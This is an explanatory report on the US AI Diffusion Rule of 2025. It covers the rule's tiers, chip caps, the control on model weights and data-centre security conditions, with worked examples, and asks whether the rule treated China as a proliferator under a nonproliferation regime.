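# The AI Diffusion Rule and China's Place in a Future AI Nonproliferation Regime

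## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what is a nonproliferation regime?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a January 2025 United States export regulation on who outside the country could obtain advanced AI chips and the most capable closed AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use (civilian and military) goods, issued it as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rule sorted the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers. Eighteen allies kept essentially unrestricted access to US chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). Most other countries could import chips up to a cap, which data centre operators could exceed if they accepted US security conditions. The remaining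 countries, including China, could expect to be refused. In May 2025, under a new president, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It removed most of the text from the regulations in November 2026.

Exporters therefore never had to comply with the full rule. It is still worth studying because BIS used it to specify, country by country, who could hold the means of building frontier AI and on what terms. States had done something similar once before, in a treaty on nuclear weapons.

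### How a US export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending a particular thing to a particular place or person. In the United States, the authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS maintains. An exporter first looks up its product on a control list, where every entry has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced computing chips, 4A090 for computers and boards that contain them, and 4E091 for the model weights that the Diffusion Rule brought under control. It then checks whether the destination and customer call for a licence. If they do, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a class of trade that BIS considers safe. If no exception fits, it applies for a licence.

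BIS sorts destinations into lettered country groups. China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. China here includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), while Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately. BIS also applies the D:5 treatment to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates, so a Chinese cloud company cannot avoid the control by taking delivery in Singapore.

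When an export requires a licence, the exporter's chances of getting one depend on the review policy, the standard officials apply to the application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why the sale should be an exception, and few can. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. It did so in 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

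The Diffusion Rule worked largely through these presumptions. It required a licence to export advanced chips to every country, but treated applications differently by destination. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries, including China, "regardless of quantity".

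Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so US export controls would matter little if they stopped at the US border. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims control over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The operative text, archived as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), places a foreign-made chip under US law if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Hardly any advanced chip factory runs without American tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier applied this claim to advanced chips bound for particular countries and customers. The Diffusion Rule extended it to chips bound for any location worldwide.

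BIS added a similar claim for AI models, with a foreign data centre in place of the factory. If the data centre used controlled chips to train a sufficiently large closed model, the model's weights were also subject to US law.

For caps and thresholds BIS needed a unit of computing power, and it uses total processing performance (TPP). The calculation takes a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip is working on:

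TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training when BIS wrote the rule, can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the result is the same. A manufacturer therefore cannot move its chip across a threshold by quoting its speed at a different bit length. TPP can also be added up across chips, and the basic allocation for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

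### Why chips and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about how people might use advanced AI models. In the preamble to *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it relied on an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist in mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and troubleshooting to someone who could not otherwise make a weapon. These were mostly forecasts about future models, and BIS presented them as such. It also expected the same models, in trusted hands, to bring large benefits in health care and education.

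Customs officers cannot inspect an AI model's capabilities, so BIS had to control something else, and chips are the easiest input to a frontier model to control. Research papers and training data can cross borders in seconds, and skilled people can move. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them in one place. American firms also dominated the chip market, which gave Washington bargaining power.

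Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it, and a thief can steal them by copying a file. Chip controls alone would not prevent that theft, so BIS also placed a licence requirement on the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about two months to perform that many.

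The licence requirement for these weights applied worldwide, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The threshold was based on the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. No existing model had reached the threshold when BIS published the rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment. BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. This second exemption was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one that is freely available, but it made the reach of the control depend on what open-weight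 developers in China and elsewhere chose to publish.

### From the first chip controls to the removal of the rule

The Diffusion Rule grew out of controls on China. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, which kept them under the threshold. A year later, the National Law Review reported that BIS had released three more rules, one on chips, one on chipmaking equipment and one adding companies to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that face special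 export restrictions. The chip rule replaced the test of connection speed with TPP. It also extended licence requirements to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to companies with Chinese headquarters operating elsewhere. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) gives the purpose as restricting technologies that China could use to modernise its military. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries' data centres.

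The 2023 rules led the US government to negotiate over chips with one Gulf state after another. G42, an Emirati technology company, got its Nvidia chips after months of talks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it had to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and accept Microsoft as a partner. US officials liked the result but wanted to reach it faster. The Diffusion Rule was meant to replace such deals with standard terms for the whole world.

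The main dates are these:

- **7 October 2022:** BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced chips for China.
- **17 November 2023:** The revised and wider chip controls take effect.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS announces the Diffusion Rule, which takes legal effect the same day but gives exporters until 15 May to comply.
- **15 January 2025:** The rule appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as 90 FR 4544.
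- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the rule, and tells its enforcement staff not to enforce it.
- **19 November 2026:** A new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", takes effect and removes most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

The rule legally ended in November 2026, when BIS formalised its rescission in the Federal Register, though many accounts date its end to May 2025, which is fair for practical purposes. Morrison Foerster noted in a 2025 update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* that BIS had yet to take this formal step. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which parts of the text still applied. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights among the parts that BIS removed. BIS kept a licence exception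 for chip manufacturing and, more importantly, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

### What a nonproliferation regime is

A nonproliferation regime is a set of rules by which states limit the spread of a dangerous technology. A proliferator is a state that acquires the technology against the rules or helps others to acquire it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same vocabulary in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), where it referred to the risks of "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models".

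The model for such regimes is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It classifies members that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members as non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

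The five recognised nuclear states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other members promise not to acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify this. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They also get some assurance that their neighbours are under the same restraint, which many governments probably valued more than the other benefits.

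The bargain is unequal, and critics have said so from the start. India never joined, objecting that the treaty permanently favored the states that happened to get nuclear weapons first. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nearly every other country is a member, although most of the states that relied on the promise of disarmament have been disappointed.

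China has been a target of nonproliferation rules, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. It qualified because it tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the treaty's cut-off date. China had no part in writing the treaty and at first denounced it, then joined in 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting and put forward identical texts in 1967, while each kept thousands of warheads for use against the other.

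Inspectors can police the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and measurable. Chips share some of these advantages, but model weights have almost none because they can be copied. The treaty offers countries access to technology if they accept conditions on its use, and the Diffusion Rule offered most countries a similar exchange. However, no other state signed the rule, and a later administration could take back anything the United States promised. China had no part in drafting the rule and was given no terms on which it could join. That leaves open whether a regime the United States wrote against China could become one that both countries lead.

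## How did the three tiers work?

The rule created a new list for the first tier, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which consists of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The third tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in an existing list, Country Group D:5. All other countries formed the second tier.

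The second tier consisted of every country not listed in the other two. It included India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation, puts the number of capped countries at about 120, but subtracting the other two tiers from the membership of the United Nations leaves closer to 150.

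The tiers applied to companies as well as countries. The first-tier licence exception was available only if the buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all in first-tier countries. A Swiss bank with a data centre in Frankfurt did not qualify because Switzerland was in the second tier, so the bank's supplier needed a licence.

Buyers who did qualify faced little paperwork. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an archived copy of the legal text, each buyer signed one certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the first tier or rent them to outsiders for training a controlled AI model. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, about 16,000 H100s.

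These rules all applied to the most powerful class of data centre chips. Gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres had a separate exception, which covered every country outside the third tier.

### How the second tier could get chips

BIS wrote the limits in TPP, and dividing them by the TPP of one H100 gives the equivalent number of chips. The earlier figure of about 15,800 is close enough for most purposes, but BIS seems to have used 15,825, because every limit it set for approved data centre companies is an exact multiple of that number.

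| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Who shared the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | One buyer, including its whole corporate group |
| Licences under the national cap | 790 million through 2027 | 50,000 | All licensed buyers in the country |
| National cap after a government agreement | Up to 1,580 million through 2027 | 100,000 | All licensed buyers in the country |
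| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | One company in one country |
| National validated end user, early 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 | One company in one country |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | One company in one country |

A chip with twice the TPP of an H100 counted twice as much toward a limit, so buyers of newer chips would have received fewer of them.

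The small-order exception was for universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company and added up its purchases from all suppliers over the calendar year, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Small orders did not count against the national cap.

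Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licensed total for the country reached 790 million TPP, and after that its policy was to refuse. This cap covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, and chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or similar contract, which made it harder to reserve part of the cap with speculative applications. Licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

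A government could as much as double its country's cap by giving assurances to the United States, but the regulation did not specify what those assurances had to include. BIS reserved a section of Supplement No. 5, directly below the first-tier list, for naming these countries, but had listed none as of January 2025.

The biggest allowances went to companies. A validated end user is a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each order. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it in two. A national validated end user could build in one named country and had to apply again for each additional one. According to BIS, companies based anywhere outside the third tier could apply, with some limitations. Once a company had the status, its new chips counted against its own allowance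 instead of the national cap.

That allowance rose by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter, to reach 320,000 for 2027. Morrison Foerster explained that BIS chose these figures to stay one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. The rule didn't limit how many companies in a country could hold the status, so a second-tier country with several approved companies could in principle have gone well beyond 320,000, although BIS would have had to approve each company.

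### The universal validated end user

The other half of the programme was for cloud companies headquartered in the first tier, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A universal validated end user needed only one authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the third tier. BIS meant to decide on complete applications within 30 days. Once authorised, the company had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

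BIS limited these companies by shares instead of fixed numbers:

- At least 75 per cent of the company's AI computing power had to stay in the first tier.
- No more than 7 per cent could go to any single country outside it.
- A company with headquarters in the United States also had to keep at least 50 per cent at home.

An American company that owns the equivalent of one million H100s, for example, must keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and the 18 partner countries combined. It can place up to 250,000 in the second tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it needs at least four countries to use its full allowance.

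The total included every advanced chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A company at the 25 per cent limit therefore had to add three chips in the first tier for each further chip it placed outside. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. The share limits encouraged this, and BIS also barred validated end users from training controlled models outside the first tier without permission. An American company with a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi could thus run frontier models there but needed permission to train them.

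### Security conditions for data centres

Both kinds of validated end user had to follow Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, which has 19 numbered paragraphs. BIS drew much of it from existing American standards for government computer systems. The main conditions were these:

- The company had to be free of ties to military and military-intelligence end users, as US export law defines them. Joint research counted as a tie.
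- It had to report joint ventures with companies from the third tier, as well as investments and loans from them. There was an exemption for very small shareholdings in companies listed on first-tier stock exchanges.
- It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from third-tier companies, which in practice meant Huawei above all.
- It had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
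- Server areas could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- The company had to store controlled model weights on devices that no other organisation used. If an interface could release data fast enough for someone to extract a model's weights within six months, users could reach it only through a narrow, well-defined API (a fixed channel for sending requests and receiving answers).
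- It had to exclude from unescorted access anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a third-tier country. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting.
- It had to track chips in transit, report thefts within 30 days, detect tampering, and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
- Twice a year it had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility. It also had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits.
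- It could not let anyone use the chips to support third-tier militaries, or for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

BIS could revoke the status of a company that broke these conditions. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with the three most technical paragraphs, on baseline security, cybersecurity and personnel.

National validated end users also had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and show how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a reply from a chip on another continent would take too long to arrive.

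The host government might have to act too. Under Supplement No. 10, a second-tier company could get national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Another part of the rule provided only that such assurances "may be sought", and it is unclear how strictly BIS would have insisted on them. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status.

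### The control on model weights

A second-tier country could get tens of thousands of chips, but its companies could hardly get controlled model weights. BIS would presume denial of a licence for any recipient headquartered outside the first tier, so on paper the rule treated a Brazilian company the same as a Chinese one for model weights.

Brazil was still better off than China in one respect. A first-tier company could keep the weights in its own data centre in Brazil and sell Brazilian customers access to the model through an API, as long as the facility met the requirements in the three technical paragraphs of the security conditions, which Perkins Coie also listed. To keep the weights in China, the company would need a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

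The control exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so a developer that passed the threshold of 10^26 operations had to know how its model compared with open models. It could compare them itself, using an average of widely used benchmarks, or ask BIS for a ruling. A benchmark average depends on which tests it includes, so close cases would have been open to dispute.

BIS's claim over weights made abroad is easiest to follow through an example. Suppose an Indian company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Mumbai, using Nvidia chips, and that the model is better than any open one. The claim would have worked as follows:

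1. The chips are subject to US export law under the foreign direct product rule.
2. The rule treats the data centre as a plant, and the chips as a major component of it.
3. The weights are the product of that plant, so they are subject to US law wherever the company sends them.
4. The company needs an American licence to send its own model to a customer in Singapore, or even to another company in India. BIS presumes denial in both cases.

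The same reasoning applied to a Chinese company that trained such a model in China on controlled American chips. The rule also covered modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned or compressed ones. It is unclear how BIS would have detected a transfer of the model between two Indian companies. Its practical leverage was over companies that needed continued access to American chips.

The control did not apply to published weights, however. The Indian company needed a licence to sell its model to one buyer in Singapore, but not to put the model online for everyone, including buyers in China. This is odd if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from particular people, but it follows from US export law, which has long left published information mostly unrestricted.

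US law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country. BIS waived this for permanent, regular employees of first-tier companies, so an American AI company did not need a licence to let a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff work with the weights.

Cloud companies had to watch for customers who trained a controlled model on rented chips and then took it to their home country. BIS added this to its list of red flags, the warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask questions. If a customer came from outside the first tier, the provider had to ask whether it planned to export the model. A provider that helped with the training without asking might be aiding a violation.

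### A worked order for 120,000 chips

Suppose BIS had kept and enforced the rule, and Malaysia wanted 120,000 H100s in the country at the start of 2026. At 15,825 TPP each, the chips would total 1,899 million TPP.

To import about 120,000 chips in a year through small orders, Malaysia would need 71 unrelated buyers, each using its full allowance of 1,700. The buyers could not pool the chips afterwards, because the exception for small orders did not cover transfers within the country. The chips would stay in 71 modest clusters, which might suit universities but would be no use to someone who wanted one large data centre.

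The buyers could import 50,000 chips under ordinary licences if no other Malaysian buyer had used any of the cap. Each application would need a purchase order, and BIS would presume approval. The buyers would not have to meet the whole list of data centre conditions, although BIS could still refuse an application if it suspected the chips would end up in China. Once the cap was reached, BIS would refuse further applications, leaving Malaysia 70,000 chips short.

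If the Malaysian government gave Washington the assurances it wanted, the cap could rise to 100,000 chips. Twelve small buyers could then import the last 20,000 without a licence. The country would have its 120,000 chips, but they would belong to many different owners, and nothing would be left under the cap for anyone else until BIS set new allocations.

Using a national validated end user would be simpler. The allowance for one company reached exactly 120,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2026, so a single Malaysian company could own the whole order without using any of the national cap. The company would have to remove its Huawei equipment, disclose its customers, vet its staff for past employment in China, and open its records and facilities to American auditors. The Malaysian government would probably have to sign an arrangement with the United States.

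The company would also need permission from BIS to train a controlled model on the chips, and it could not store the weights of anyone else's controlled model in its own facility. It could run open-weight models, train smaller models of its own, and rent out computing power for other permitted uses. That would be enough for many national AI projects, but not for a government that wanted a domestic company at the frontier.

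Malaysia could instead invite an American cloud company with universal status. The security conditions would fall on that company, and the chips would not count against the Malaysian cap. But the 120,000 H100s could make up no more than 7 per cent of the company's total, so it would need to own the equivalent of at least 1.7 million worldwide. Only the very largest cloud companies could have managed this alone, though two companies with about 860,000 each could have split the order.

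The American company could keep frontier model weights in its Malaysian data centre, but the local company could not. The American data centre would give Malaysians nearby access to better models, on chips that belonged to someone else. The rule made every second-tier country that wanted large-scale computing power choose between owning the chips, with limits on the models, and having the models on chips owned by a foreign company.

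### The same order from a Chinese company

Under the rule as BIS first wrote it, an exporter would need a licence to ship 120,000 H100s to a Shanghai company for a data centre there, as it would for most large orders. BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

A smaller order would not help, because the small-order exception excluded the third tier. The company could not buy even one H100 without a licence. China had no national cap, and its government could not earn one by giving assurances. The older, general version of the validated end user programme listed China and India as eligible destinations, but BIS barred data centres in China from both new versions. One exception remained open to Chinese buyers, but it covered only chips outside the top data centre class, which ruled out the H100. The exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping.

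If the company ordered through a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, even if half of Malaysia's cap were unused. The subsidiary also could not use the small-order exception or become a national validated end user.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in France would do no better. It would need a licence, because having a parent in China ruled out the first-tier exception. The original text presumed approval for deliveries to France and denial for deliveries to Chinese-owned companies. It was unclear which presumption applied to a Chinese-owned company in France, though BIS surely meant denial. After the January 2026 amendments, the codified text in *Regional stability*, on the government's online eCFR, gave priority to the third-tier policy wherever more than one policy applied.

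A minority stake was more promising. If the Chinese company bought 20 per cent of a Malaysian data centre operator, the operator's headquarters and ultimate parent would still be in Malaysia, so the presumption of denial would not apply automatically. The operator could seek licences under the national cap, and BIS would have to decide whether the Chinese shareholder made diversion likely. If the operator applied for validated status, it would have to report the stake, and BIS would assess whether it gave China any ownership, control or influence. The stake could well have ruled the operator out of validated status.

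The Chinese company could also leave the chips with a Malaysian owner and rent time on them. Validated end users could not rent chips to Chinese military or intelligence customers for any purpose, and BIS barred them from renting out chips to train controlled models for any customer from outside the first tier. But the training ban did not cover models below the control threshold, and BIS's conditions expressly allowed renting for inference, which means running an already trained model. So an ordinary Chinese technology company could have used thousands of H100s in a data centre abroad, even though it could not lawfully import any.

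## Did the rule treat China as a proliferator?

The rule kept advanced chips from Chinese buyers, but an ordinary trade embargo would have done the same, so this alone doesn't show that the rule treated China as a proliferator. People use that word in three senses. It can mean a country that others refuse to supply because of what it might do with a technology. It can mean a country that gets the technology anyway through front companies and middlemen, as Pakistan did in the 1970s when it bought centrifuge parts in Europe. Or it can mean a country that passes the technology on, as China did in the early 1980s when, by most accounts, it gave Pakistan a bomb design.

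BIS treated China as a country that should be denied the chips but was getting them anyway. The rule contains little about China passing AI on to others.

### What officials said about China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the preamble with "malicious actors", a phrase that covers terrorists as well as governments. It cited a Department of Homeland Security report that AI could help states and non-state groups develop weapons of mass destruction. This is the standard nonproliferation argument that fewer people can misuse a dangerous tool if fewer people have it. BIS gave a more specific reason for requiring licences worldwide. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide, quotes BIS's explanation that Chinese companies had used "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations" to buy controlled chips.

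Officials avoided naming China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo referred to "our foreign adversaries", and Jake Sullivan to "countries of concern". Nobody quoted in the release used the word "proliferation". Officials spoke more plainly to journalists. According to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025), they said they wanted to keep AI from fuelling Beijing's military development.

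The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was most open about China in a companion rule released a day after the Diffusion Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS wrote that China wanted advanced chips and AI models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, for example through better weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons, and faster military planning and logistics. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so BIS was worried about an existing nuclear power becoming stronger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does little about that problem, because it limits who may have nuclear weapons but not how good the five recognised arsenals can become.

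BIS warned of "unchecked proliferation" of AI models on its public information page, but US export law uses the word loosely. One factor the government must weigh under a section of the Export Control Reform Act is how well a control limits the proliferation of a technology in foreign countries (Cremean 2026, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*). In that sense, proliferation includes the spread of chips even to an ally such as Canada.

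The rule's legal form is better evidence than its vocabulary. BIS gives a reason for every control it imposes, and the available reasons include nuclear nonproliferation, missile technology, and chemical and biological weapons. It put the worldwide chip licence under "regional stability" instead, as the law firm Covington & Burling explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

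BIS also keeps separate lists of countries that raise nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile concerns. It used the arms embargo list for the refused group instead. Covington counts 23 countries on that list, including Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Central African Republic, which no one expects to train a frontier model. The United States stopped selling arms to China in 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, so China was already on the list for reasons unrelated to AI.

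### Recipient, destination or supplier

The rule's text fully supports describing China as a forbidden recipient, since BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for any quantity of top data centre chips. But BIS had adopted that policy in October 2022, and Covington describes the Diffusion Rule as maintaining the existing strict controls on China. For China, the rule mainly added a control on model weights and limits on training large models in rented data centres. Most of the other new requirements applied to countries that BIS was willing to supply.

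The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified those requirements largely by pointing to diversion to China. In the companion rule, BIS reported "persistent efforts" to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It explained that the Diffusion Rule had extended the licence requirement to more destinations to counter Chinese transshipment, diversion and use of data centres abroad.

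However, only some of these activities clearly broke US law. Smuggling a chip to Shenzhen did, but renting time on the same kind of chip in a Malaysian data centre apparently did not. If a proliferator is a state that acquires technology against the rules, some of what BIS wanted to stop became proliferation only when BIS changed the rules.

It is also unclear how much of the evasion the Chinese state was responsible for. The Bureau of Industry and Security mostly described evasion by companies, but when it announced the companion rule it accused several of them, including the chip designer Sophgo, of acting "at the behest of Beijing". There is little doubt that smuggling took place. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes it as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets, and compares it to the spread of spyware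 through intermediaries.

There is much less about China as a supplier. The companion rule cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that China could export its "digital authoritarian ecosystem" to help other governments with surveillance. That is a worry about China spreading AI surveillance systems, whereas the Diffusion Rule was about frontier models and the chips to train them.

Two parts of the Diffusion Rule touched on Chinese supply. Approved data centres had to stop depending on advanced Huawei equipment. A Chinese company also needed a US licence to export a controlled model it had trained on American chips, but so did an Indian company, which suggests that BIS was not thinking of China in particular.

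The exemption for published weights is hard to reconcile with a fear of China as a supplier, since it let Chinese developers release their best models to the whole world. But BIS had no practical way to prevent such a release, so it may have exempted published weights only because it thought it couldn't enforce a restriction on them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw a different danger in Chinese supply. Its paper *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the exemption gave second-tier countries a reason to turn to open-source AI, whose leading contributor and patron was China. On this view, China was competing for customers, and Washington stood to lose influence over them.

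### The rule beside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, with changes that other states won in negotiation | BIS and other US agencies |
| Who consented? | Every member state | No other government, though companies accepted conditions in order to get chips |
| What did the holders owe? | No transfer of weapons to anyone, cooperation on civilian nuclear technology, and good-faith talks on disarmament | Nothing binding towards other countries |
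| Who judged compliance? | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which can report a state to the UN Security Council | BIS |
| Who could leave? | Any member, on three months' notice | The United States, at any time |

The treaty is less fair in practice than the table suggests. Inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons, and each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto in the Security Council. Still, a government that joins knows its obligations and what it has been promised in return.

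BIS asked for public comments on the Diffusion Rule only after the rule was in force. Foreign governments and companies could comment, and the official record lists 67 comments in all (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but BIS could ignore any of them. BIS was no more bound by the commitments it offered other countries, and within four months it had announced that it would withdraw them.

The treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes from transferring weapons even to their closest allies, whereas the rule allowed 18 partners to have almost as many chips as they could pay for. The treaty was meant to keep the number of nuclear-weapon states at five, while BIS kept the right to add partners to its list. The treaty also commits the five to disarmament talks, but Sullivan, presenting the rule, spoke of a responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership".

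A second-tier country could avoid most of the rule by not using American chips, since US jurisdiction followed the chips and the technology behind them. That was hard to do in 2025, when there were few good alternatives.

The most important difference for China is how a country becomes a recognised holder. China qualified under the treaty by testing a bomb before its cutoff date, whether or not the United States liked or trusted it. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country's AI capability did not affect its tier, so China would have remained in the refused group even if a Chinese company had trained the best model in the world in 2025.

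### The case for calling it nonproliferation

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, describes the chip controls as a "de facto non-proliferation regime". There was no treaty, but the description fits how the controls worked. A few suppliers controlled a physical input that was very hard to make. They refused it to some buyers and sold it to others who accepted safeguards. BIS required tracking, tamper checks and regular chip counts, which are similar to the measures used in nuclear inspections.

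The Nuclear Suppliers Group may be a closer comparison than the treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to agree among themselves on conditions for selling it, without needing the buyers' consent. The group is widely accepted as part of the nonproliferation regime, so the lack of consent does not by itself disqualify the Diffusion Rule. But the group decides by consensus, and China has been a member since 2004. BIS decided without even the formal agreement of the Netherlands or Taiwan, on which the chip supply depends.

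The rule's treatment of rented chips fits the nonproliferation reading less well. Gibson Dunn presents the rule as an attempt to close the loophole that let Chinese companies use foreign data centres. BIS closed it only in part, since ordinary Chinese companies could still rent chips for smaller training runs and for inference. The rule would therefore have failed to keep China from having AI at all, but its text fits better with the narrower aim of keeping China from the largest training runs.

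### An embargo or an industrial policy

"Embargo" describes China's own position better, and Gibson Dunn calls the treatment of the third tier an "effective embargo". One difference between an embargo and a nonproliferation rule is that the latter gives its target a way to comply. A state that nuclear inspectors suspect can clear its name by opening its facilities. BIS set no conditions under which China could leave the refused group, and a Chinese company could not earn better treatment by accepting audits or giving up military customers. BIS also objected to China making its own advanced chips, and gave that as its reason for acting against Sophgo.

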